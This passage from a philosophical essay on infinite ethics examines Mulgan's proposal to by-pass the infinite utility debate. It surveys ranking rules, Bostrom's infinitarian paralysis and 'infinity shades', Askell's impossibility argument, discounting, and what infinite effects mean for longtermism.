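Climenhaga (2018), in *Infinite Value and the Best of All Possible Worlds*, argues against treating times as basic by comparing two worlds. In one, God creates one person a day, who lives only for that day and enjoys one unit of well-being. In the other, God creates the same people two at a time, persons 1 and 2 on the first day, persons 3 and 4 on the second, and so on. Each day's total is now two units instead of one, but everyone has exactly the same life as before. Climenhaga thinks the second world is clearly no better, and in a footnote refers readers to the early pages of Mulgan's article for comparison.

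These same two sequences make ranking rules look attractive. Two units for ever seems obviously better than one unit for ever because we imagine someone enjoying the extra unit.

Climenhaga extends the point to moments within a single life. In the example, only one conscious being exists, and its daily well-being is (1, 2, 3, …). If it had napped on the first day, the sequence would have been (0, 1, 2, …). Every day would have been one unit worse, yet Climenhaga denies that the world would have been worse. This example is less convincing. Although the being gets the same good days in the same order, by the end of any day it has had less total well-being than it would have had without the nap, and the shortfall keeps growing.

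Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, report the same kind of objection from Mulgan's article. They list Mulgan with Hamkins and Montero as critics who think Vallentyne and Kagan's proposal gives too much significance to where people are in space and time, because rearranging the people can change the ranking. Together with Climenhaga's footnote, this suggests that Mulgan objected to the role the ranking rules give to position, as well as to the pairs of worlds they leave unranked.

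A utilitarian might conclude that persons should be the basic locations, although Wilkinson chooses regions of space and time to avoid widespread incomparability. But choosing persons still leaves unclear what counts as one person. Briggs and Nolan discuss the philosopher David Lewis's example of Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and whose memories, ambitions and character change completely every 137 years. On Lewis's theory, a person is the largest collection of life-stages that have the right psychological connections to one another, so every 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life makes up a different person. If time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many persons share Methuselah's body on his 300th birthday.

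Briggs and Nolan ask whether we should bring a birthday cake to a party. If the cake only gives pleasure, it benefits some of these persons and harms none. They then suppose that it gives 10 units of pleasure but causes indigestion the next morning, which takes away 20. Some of the persons at the party end before morning and get only the pleasure, while others begin after the party and get only the indigestion. Since some persons now lose, a principle that requires that nobody loses no longer applies. Vallentyne and Kagan's sums don't help either, because if time is continuous there are too many persons to list one after another, even in an infinite list.

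If the moments of Methuselah's life were the basic locations instead, there would be no infinity. The cake would bring 10 − 20 = −10 units, so we should leave it at home. Briggs and Nolan use the case to question a combination of views about persons and welfare, but it is also relevant to Mulgan's first step, because deciding what bears value can determine whether a utilitarian faces an infinite total.

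### What by-passing could mean

According to Mulgan's abstract, the best way forward for utilitarians is "to by-pass the infinite utility debate altogether". Vallentyne and Kagan instead rank infinite futures by a new rule, while Hamkins and Montero deny that more value at every location makes a world better. Since Mulgan's advice is for utilitarians, it can't simply be to give up utilitarianism.

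Later authors disagree about where the proposal belongs. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism*, a 2018 conference abstract, lists it with some of Bostrom's work under "bounded domains" without explanation. A theory's domain rule determines which locations count when an act is assessed. The usual rule counts the whole universe. A bounded domain would exclude some locations, perhaps those after a certain date or those the act doesn't affect, in the hope that the rest have a finite total. Bostrom, who examines such restrictions at length and finds serious drawbacks in them, cites Mulgan only among contributors to the debate on ranking rules.

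The label also fits poorly with the objection that Briggs and Nolan report. According to the conference abstract, every approach on its list needs an order such as position in space and time. A boundary at a certain date or distance would give position even more weight than SBI2 does, since people beyond it would not count at all. Someone who objects that the ranking rules give position too much weight would presumably draw the boundary another way, for example around the people an act affects. Mulgan may have proposed a bounded domain, but the only evidence is one unexplained entry in a list.

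### A by-pass or a better rule?

The soccer team example doesn't justify by-passing the debate. Once we settle whether players or positions are basic, Weak Pareto either gives an answer or clearly doesn't apply, and the argument from B, B′ and B″ supports that answer. If confusion about locations were the only problem, utilitarians would just need to state their rules more carefully.

The gaps in the rules could also be temporary. Bostrom considers the suggestion that the ranking project is open-ended, so whenever we find a pair of worlds that no principle covers, we add a clause recording our intuition about it. Even an unfinished set of principles might cover the choices people are likely to face. Bostrom answers that a finished ranking would still not show *how much* better one world is than another. But that is a reason to try applying the rules to expected values, as Arntzenius does,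 before leaving the debate.

Lauwers and Vallentyne supply a stronger argument for a by-pass, though they don't intend one. They consider pairs of worlds in which the gains and the losses are both infinite, and suggest that these worlds are incomparable if the locations have no natural order. This follows if we add one more principle about what they call restricted transfers. Such a transfer takes value from a location above zero and gives it to a location below zero, without carrying either past zero. Changing (−1, 3) to (0, 2) is a restricted transfer, but changing it to (1, 1) is not. Under the new principle, a world that is better than another remains better after any number of restricted transfers within it, even infinitely many.

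A simple case shows why this leads to incomparability. Suppose that (1, −1, 1, −1, …) is better than a world of zeros. Now transfer one unit from each location with 1 to a different location with −1, using only every second −1. There are enough of these to receive all the units. The result contains only zeros and infinitely many −1s, so it is worse than the world of zeros. But the principle implies that it is better than the world of zeros, so the original world can't be better either.

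Reversing the signs shows that it can't be worse either. If the two worlds were equally good, adding one unit to the first would make it better, and the same transfers would then produce the same contradiction. The two worlds are therefore incomparable.

Lauwers and Vallentyne prove that, for unordered locations that are the same in both worlds, exactly one ranking rule satisfies this principle, transitivity and their other three principles. They call the new principle plausible but leave its defence for another occasion. If it is true, utilitarians who treat persons as basic and accept the other principles already have the best rule, and it treats every pair of worlds with both infinite gains and infinite losses as incomparable.

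How much this matters depends on how often our choices produce such pairs. Climenhaga thinks that in an infinite world even a small change could affect infinitely many locations, for better and for worse. The argument assumes that God responds to each evil for ever, for instance by reconciling the people involved, so that preventing an evil alters their endless lives in countless ways. A utilitarian who rejects the theology still faces the problem. If history never ends, and small changes in who meets whom affect who later exists and how they live, ordinary acts may well bring both infinite gains and infinite losses. The correct rule would then almost never help anyone decide, which is a good reason to look for guidance elsewhere.

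Expected values may again help. We usually have no idea whether an act will make things better or worse a million years from now. If the good and bad possibilities balance at each distant location, that location's expected value is the same whatever we do, and the acts differ only in their nearer, foreseeable effects. A ranking rule could then compare the acts by a finite sum. Someone who wanted to by-pass infinity might hope for something close to this, but it still depends on a ranking rule. It also requires locations that exist whichever act we choose, and persons often don't meet that condition.

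### Which moral code to teach

In later books and articles, Mulgan shifts his focus from ranking outcomes to choosing rules. According to the publisher's summary of *Future People* (2006), he claims that most puzzles in value theory are really puzzles about right action. The summary's example is Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. Mulgan holds that such puzzles can be solved only by replacing strict consequentialism with a more moderate kind, and he develops a rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules that would have the best consequences.

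Extending this diagnosis to infinite futures would give "by-pass" a clear meaning. If the paralysis comes from a theory of right action that makes every choice depend on the value of the whole world, utilitarians could change that theory and leave the ranking of infinite worlds unfinished. This link between the two projects is a conjecture. The summary doesn't mention infinite utility, and the 2002 article appeared four years before the book.

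*How should utilitarians think about the future?* (Mulgan, 2017) makes "What moral code should we teach the next generation?" the central question of utilitarianism. It does so because many present moral issues call for a collective response to prevent future harm, and existing forms of rule utilitarianism do not accommodate the distant future. Mulgan's new theory is meant to adapt to any credible future, from a world broken by climate change to a digital or virtual one.

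Whether the new question avoids infinite totals depends on how we compare the codes. If we judge them by all their consequences, the totals may again be infinite, and since different people would probably be born under different codes, Weak Pareto for persons wouldn't rank them. If we judge the codes only by how the next generation fares, the totals are finite, but the theory leaves out the distant future, which Mulgan wants rule utilitarians to take into account.

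## Whether leaving infinity aside works, and what it means for longtermism

A less drastic way to leave infinity aside than ignoring the distant future is to count only what an act changes. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, gives a case that shows the appeal of this. In a universe with infinitely many people, you can save either one person from a painful death or five others, and your choice has no other effects:

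| Person | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Save five | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |

The totals are equally infinite, so they give no reason to prefer either act. But five of the six people affected live if one act is chosen, only one lives if the other is, and everyone else fares the same either way.

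If no act changes the value of an infinite world, all acts are equally good, a result Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis. Under a theory with this result, causing a genocide is no worse than preventing one, and Bostrom thinks we must reject any such theory. A utilitarian can avoid the result in Wilkinson's case by changing the domain rule so that only the six people count. Lauwers and Vallentyne's comparison of gains and losses gives the same answer without excluding anyone, because each unaffected person adds a difference of zero.

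### Counting only what an act causes

Bostrom's causal approach changes the domain rule. We estimate the value of the changes each act would cause, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the value of the whole world. In Bostrom's example, an endless line of people alternates between well-being of 1 and −1, and you can raise one happy person from 1 to 2. The line has no total well-being with or without this change, but the change itself is worth one unit, so you ought to make it.

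This has a drawback for utilitarians, who normally say that we should help people because helping makes the world better. If the world's value is the ordinary sum, the causal approach gives us a duty to help even though the sum is undefined whatever we do. Bostrom thinks a utilitarian might be willing to accept this. A utilitarian who ranks worlds by gains and losses avoids the problem, because a world in which one person gains and nobody loses then counts as better. But in that case the ranking rule already explains why we should help, and the new domain rule adds nothing.

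Uncertainty causes more serious trouble. According to relativity, we can't influence anything outside our future light cone, the region that a light signal sent from here and now could reach. Cosmology suggests that this region contains finitely many lives, but current physics could be wrong. Suppose a donation has a one-in-a-million chance of affecting infinitely many people, some for better and some for worse, and will otherwise save one life. To find its expected value, we multiply the value of each possible change by its probability and add the results. The first change has no defined value, so the sum has none either, however small the probability. The same is true of every other act that might have infinite effects, so the paralysis returns.

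We could stipulate that nothing outside the light cone counts. Bostrom replies that we would then have to ignore effects outside it even if we came to think that faster-than-light influence was quite likely. The stipulation also might not keep the effects finite, because in a steady-state universe, or an infinite one that passes through endless cycles, influences slower than light could still reach infinitely many people.

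### Ignoring infinite possibilities

Another option is to ignore the possibilities that cause the trouble. We might ignore everything very improbable, but it is hard to set the threshold. We shouldn't ignore the risk of a nuclear accident, and Bostrom points out that an infinite world is more probable than a meltdown at any particular reactor, so a threshold that excluded infinite worlds would exclude that meltdown too. Under the rule he calls "infinity shades", we instead ignore every possible world that contains infinite value, however probable, and choose the act with the highest expected value in the finite worlds that remain.

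This rule considers only which act would be better if the world is finite, so it gives familiar advice in everyday choices, such as feeding the hungry rather than starving them. The rule fails if an act would clearly and directly bring about infinite value, but we may never face such a choice.

Bostrom's Research Council case is harder to dismiss. In it, you must fund one of two groups of physicists. The Oxford group wants to study a theory that implies an infinite world, and the Cambridge group one that implies a finite world. The Oxford application is slightly stronger, and you believe that funding research on a correct theory does more good than funding research on a false one.

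Suppose you think the world is 90 per cent likely to be infinite, and that funding the correct theory would do ten extra units of good. The expected bonus is nine units for Oxford and one for Cambridge. If you wear infinity shades, you disregard every case in which the Oxford theory is correct, so only Cambridge can earn the bonus. If the bonus outweighs Oxford's slight advantage on other grounds, you fund Cambridge. Raising the probability of an infinite world to 99 per cent makes no difference. The rule was supposed to keep strange possibilities from dominating our choices, but here it gives the wrong answer to an ordinary question about a research budget.

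We can reduce the distortion by combining the two approaches, so that we count only the effects of our acts and ignore only the possibilities in which those effects are infinite. We would then take the Oxford theory into account again, unless it also implied that we have infinite influence. Bostrom considers this the only potentially useful combination for someone who thinks that the arrangement of value in space and time doesn't matter, but it still rests on an ad hoc exclusion.

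Bostrom also considers an "extended decision rule" that gives infinite possibilities priority and uses finite ones to break ties. We first maximize the probability of infinite good with at most finite bad, minus the probability of the reverse. If several acts tie, we choose the one that would be best if the world were finite. This rule stays closer to utilitarianism, but finite possibilities count only when the tie is exact. Increasing the probability of infinite good by 0.00000000000001 per cent would justify laying waste to a million human species. Bostrom thinks it would be almost miraculous if our hunches about the strange ways an act could produce infinite good or infinite bad cancelled out exactly.

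### Infinitely many similar agents

The causal approach also assumes that only the effects of an act matter. Evidential decision theory instead evaluates an act by how we should expect the world to be if we perform it, including things the act doesn't cause. In an infinite universe, there may well be infinitely many exact copies of you facing the same choice. If you save a drowning child, that is evidence that your copies are saving children too. The act then makes an infinite difference to what you should expect, even though you cause only one rescue.

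Bostrom sees a possible advantage in treating the acts of all the copies as a single act. That act can raise the amount of well-being per unit of space and time throughout the universe. Ordinary kindness would then have a much stronger link to infinite value than any speculation about gods or future physics, so the speculation would no longer dominate. This works only if we use the average density of well-being instead of the total, which remains undefined.

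The evidential link makes Wilkinson's easy case hard for a utilitarian who compares gains and losses person by person. If infinitely many copies each save five people instead of one, infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose, so the comparison doesn't rank the two choices. A rule that uses positions in space could still favour saving the five, because the gains outnumber the losses five to one around every copy.

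Rejecting evidential decision theory may not be enough to avoid this. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, note that even a small degree of belief in the theory could matter if we treat uncertainty about decision theory like uncertainty about facts.

### Whether ranking rules do better

Tarsney and Wilkinson extend the comparison of gains and losses to uncertain outcomes. For each location and each level of value it might have, we subtract the second act's probability of producing that level from the first act's, then multiply the result by the value. If the products have a positive sum whatever order we add them in, the first act is better. The rule treats a location that doesn't exist as having value zero.

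Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule lets us ignore effects that we can't predict, even if there are infinitely many of them. For example, some versions of the standard cosmological model imply that random fluctuations will keep producing conscious brains forever after the stars have died. Our acts today may affect which of these brains appear, but we have no idea how, so each has the same probability whatever we do. The causal approach would still have to count these effects. So for many ordinary decisions, a ranking rule achieves the purpose of the by-pass better than the by-pass does.

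Arntzenius goes further and proposes ranking acts by the expected value at each location. Wilkinson argues against this with the case of a new energy source whose benefits end but whose pollution never does. In a simpler case of the same kind, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss *k*, period *k* gains 2^(*k*+1) units, and every other period, for ever, loses one unit. The expected gain is 1.5 units in the first period, 1.25 in the second, 1.125 in the third, and more than one in every later period. Yet whenever the head comes, one period gains a finite amount and the others together lose an infinite amount. Ranking by local expected values therefore favours a gamble that is certain to make things worse. Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule doesn't rank the gamble against doing nothing.

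The theorems of Zame (2007) and Lauwers (2010) mean that no explicit rule can fill all the gaps. An ultrafilter, a mathematical object that sorts sets of locations into "large" and "small", can produce a complete ranking, but not one that can be explicitly described. In an endless numbered row of people, it must treat either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered people as the large group. Giving one unit to each person in that group is then better than giving one unit to each person in the other. Tarsney and Wilkinson observe that it is very hard to imagine what could make one ultrafilter the morally correct one.

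Askell argues that the gaps are not confined to unusual pairs of worlds. The argument has four axioms:

1. The Pareto principle for persons: a world is better if someone gains and nobody loses.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. The Permutation Principle: we can exchange the people in a pair of worlds without altering the qualitative features of the worlds or the qualitative relations between them.
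4. Qualitativeness: if one world is at least as good as another, the same holds for any pair of worlds that duplicates them qualitatively.

A simple case shows how the axioms lead to incomparability even when two worlds have nobody in common. Each of these worlds has infinitely many planets, and everyone is either happy or unhappy:

| World | Happy people on each planet | Inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
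| A | nine in ten | first group |
| B | one in ten | second group |
| A′ | nine in ten | second group |
| B′ | one in ten | first group |

Suppose that A is at least as good as B. Then A′ is at least as good as B′, because the second pair duplicates the first with the people exchanged. Every world contains infinitely many happy and infinitely many unhappy people, so we can choose who lives where in A′. We arrange the second group so that one person who is happy in B is unhappy in A′, and everyone else fares the same in both. By the Pareto principle, B is better than A′. We likewise arrange the first group so that one person who is unhappy in A is happy in B′, and everyone else fares the same in both, so B′ is better than A. A is then at least as good as B, which is better than A′, which is at least as good as B′, which is better than A, so A would be better than itself.

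If we suppose instead that B is at least as good as A, we can reach the same contradiction by arranging the people to reverse the gains and losses. The two worlds must therefore be incomparable, although most people would surely choose the one in which nine people in ten are happy. Askell thinks that giving up any of the axioms would be highly undesirable. Wilkinson, who argues that theories based on adding up value can still work in an infinite universe, gives up the Pareto principle for persons. Anyone who can't believe that A and B are incomparable has good reason to do the same, despite the cases in which positions in space and time seem to matter too much.

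### What is at stake for longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider a stronger version, on which the value of our present acts depends mainly on their possible effects on the far future. In the simplest argument for it, we add up everyone's well-being, give each person equal weight whenever they live, and rank acts by expected value. Suppose 10^15 people with good lives might exist if humanity survives. An act that raises the chance of survival by one in a million is then worth a billion such lives in expectation.

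An infinite universe doesn't undermine this argument if our acts have predictable effects on only a finite part of it. But longtermists try to influence whether humanity survives and which values prevail, and their efforts may well have infinite effects. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or to run infinitely many computations in a finite time. These possibilities are remote, but anything that helps humanity survive makes them slightly more likely.

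If everyone in such a future would have a good life, Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule supports longtermism even more strongly. Raising the probability of an endless happy population from 50 to 51 per cent adds an expected 0.01 of a life at each of infinitely many locations, which outweighs any finite loss. If the future would contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, the same increase in probability brings infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses, and the rule does not determine whether the increase is an improvement.

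Trying to improve the values of a future society can have the same result. In another of Tarsney and Wilkinson's cases, an endless population might have well-being of (2, 6, 2, 6, …) or, under more egalitarian values, (3, 4, 3, 4, …). Shifting one percentage point of probability from the second outcome to the first lowers expected well-being by 0.01 units at half of the locations and raises it by 0.02 units at the other half. We can add these changes up in order and prefer the first outcome if the locations are times, but not if they are people with no natural order.

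Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that infinite effects will either leave this case for longtermism intact or undermine it by making our options incomparable. They hope the correct theory will avoid widespread incomparability, but admit that nobody has found such a theory. If widespread incomparability can't be avoided, they think we should give up the theory of value behind the argument. Leaving infinity aside would preserve the argument from a vast finite future, but only by excluding the outcomes that matter most on the longtermist's own principles. Ignoring small probabilities could weaken even the finite argument, which often relies on a small chance of making an enormous difference.

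Discounting is another way to keep the future's total value finite. If the value of well-being falls by the 2 per cent a year that many economists use, an endless future with one unit a year is worth 51 units today. But a unit enjoyed 500 years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a unit today, which undermines most of the case for longtermism. Discounting doesn't guarantee a finite total either, since well-being might grow faster than the discount rate, and an infinite universe would require a discount for distance in space as well.

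Sam Enright's undergraduate dissertation, *Infinite Ethics and the Social Discount Rate* (2025), defends discounting, arguing that nobody has yet proposed a better solution. In *My Dissertation*, Enright calls this view "extremely unpopular". Part of the argument relies on reading Zame's theorem as showing that even a partial ranking can't be explicit. That reading is too strong, because the comparison of gains and losses is an explicit partial ranking that satisfies Weak Pareto and ignores finite rearrangements.

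Enright's preferred example is *limit-discounted utilitarianism*, which Jonsson and Voorneveld proposed in 2018. It discounts the differences between two futures, then lets the discount rate shrink towards zero. This ranks (1, 3, 0, 1, 3, 0, …) above (2, 0, 2, 2, 0, 2, …), which the catching-up rule leaves unranked. The differences are −1, 3 and −2, repeated forever, and their discounted sum approaches 1/3 as the discount rate approaches zero. The method is attractive, but it hardly supports discounting in the usual sense, because in the limit, swapping the well-being of someone alive today with that of someone in a million years makes no difference. It is better seen as another ranking rule, and like the catching-up rule, it works only if locations come in order.

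Joe Carlsmith's Oxford dissertation, *A Stranger Priority?*, treats infinite ethics as part of the possible objection that longtermist reasoning leads to ever stranger conclusions. Infinite ethics threatens the principle that position in space and time has no moral significance of its own, which longtermists use to argue that future people count as much as present ones. Rules that compare growing regions violate this principle. Under such a rule, pulling every planet in an infinite universe an inch closer together would be worth adding any finite number of dystopias. The example is Carlsmith's, and *Infinite Ethics and the Social Discount Rate* repeats it. It doesn't show that distant people matter less than near ones, but longtermists who adopt such a rule can no longer dismiss discounting simply by saying that position never matters.

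Carlsmith advises us to help humanity reach a wiser and more capable future, and to let our successors deal with infinity when they understand it better. This is more sensible than acting now on a speculative argument about infinite value, and it would keep much of what longtermists already want to do. But making humanity more likely to survive may also make endless populations of both good and bad lives more likely. Carlsmith's advice therefore depends on the hope that wiser successors would make such futures better, and that there is a ranking on which they could be better.
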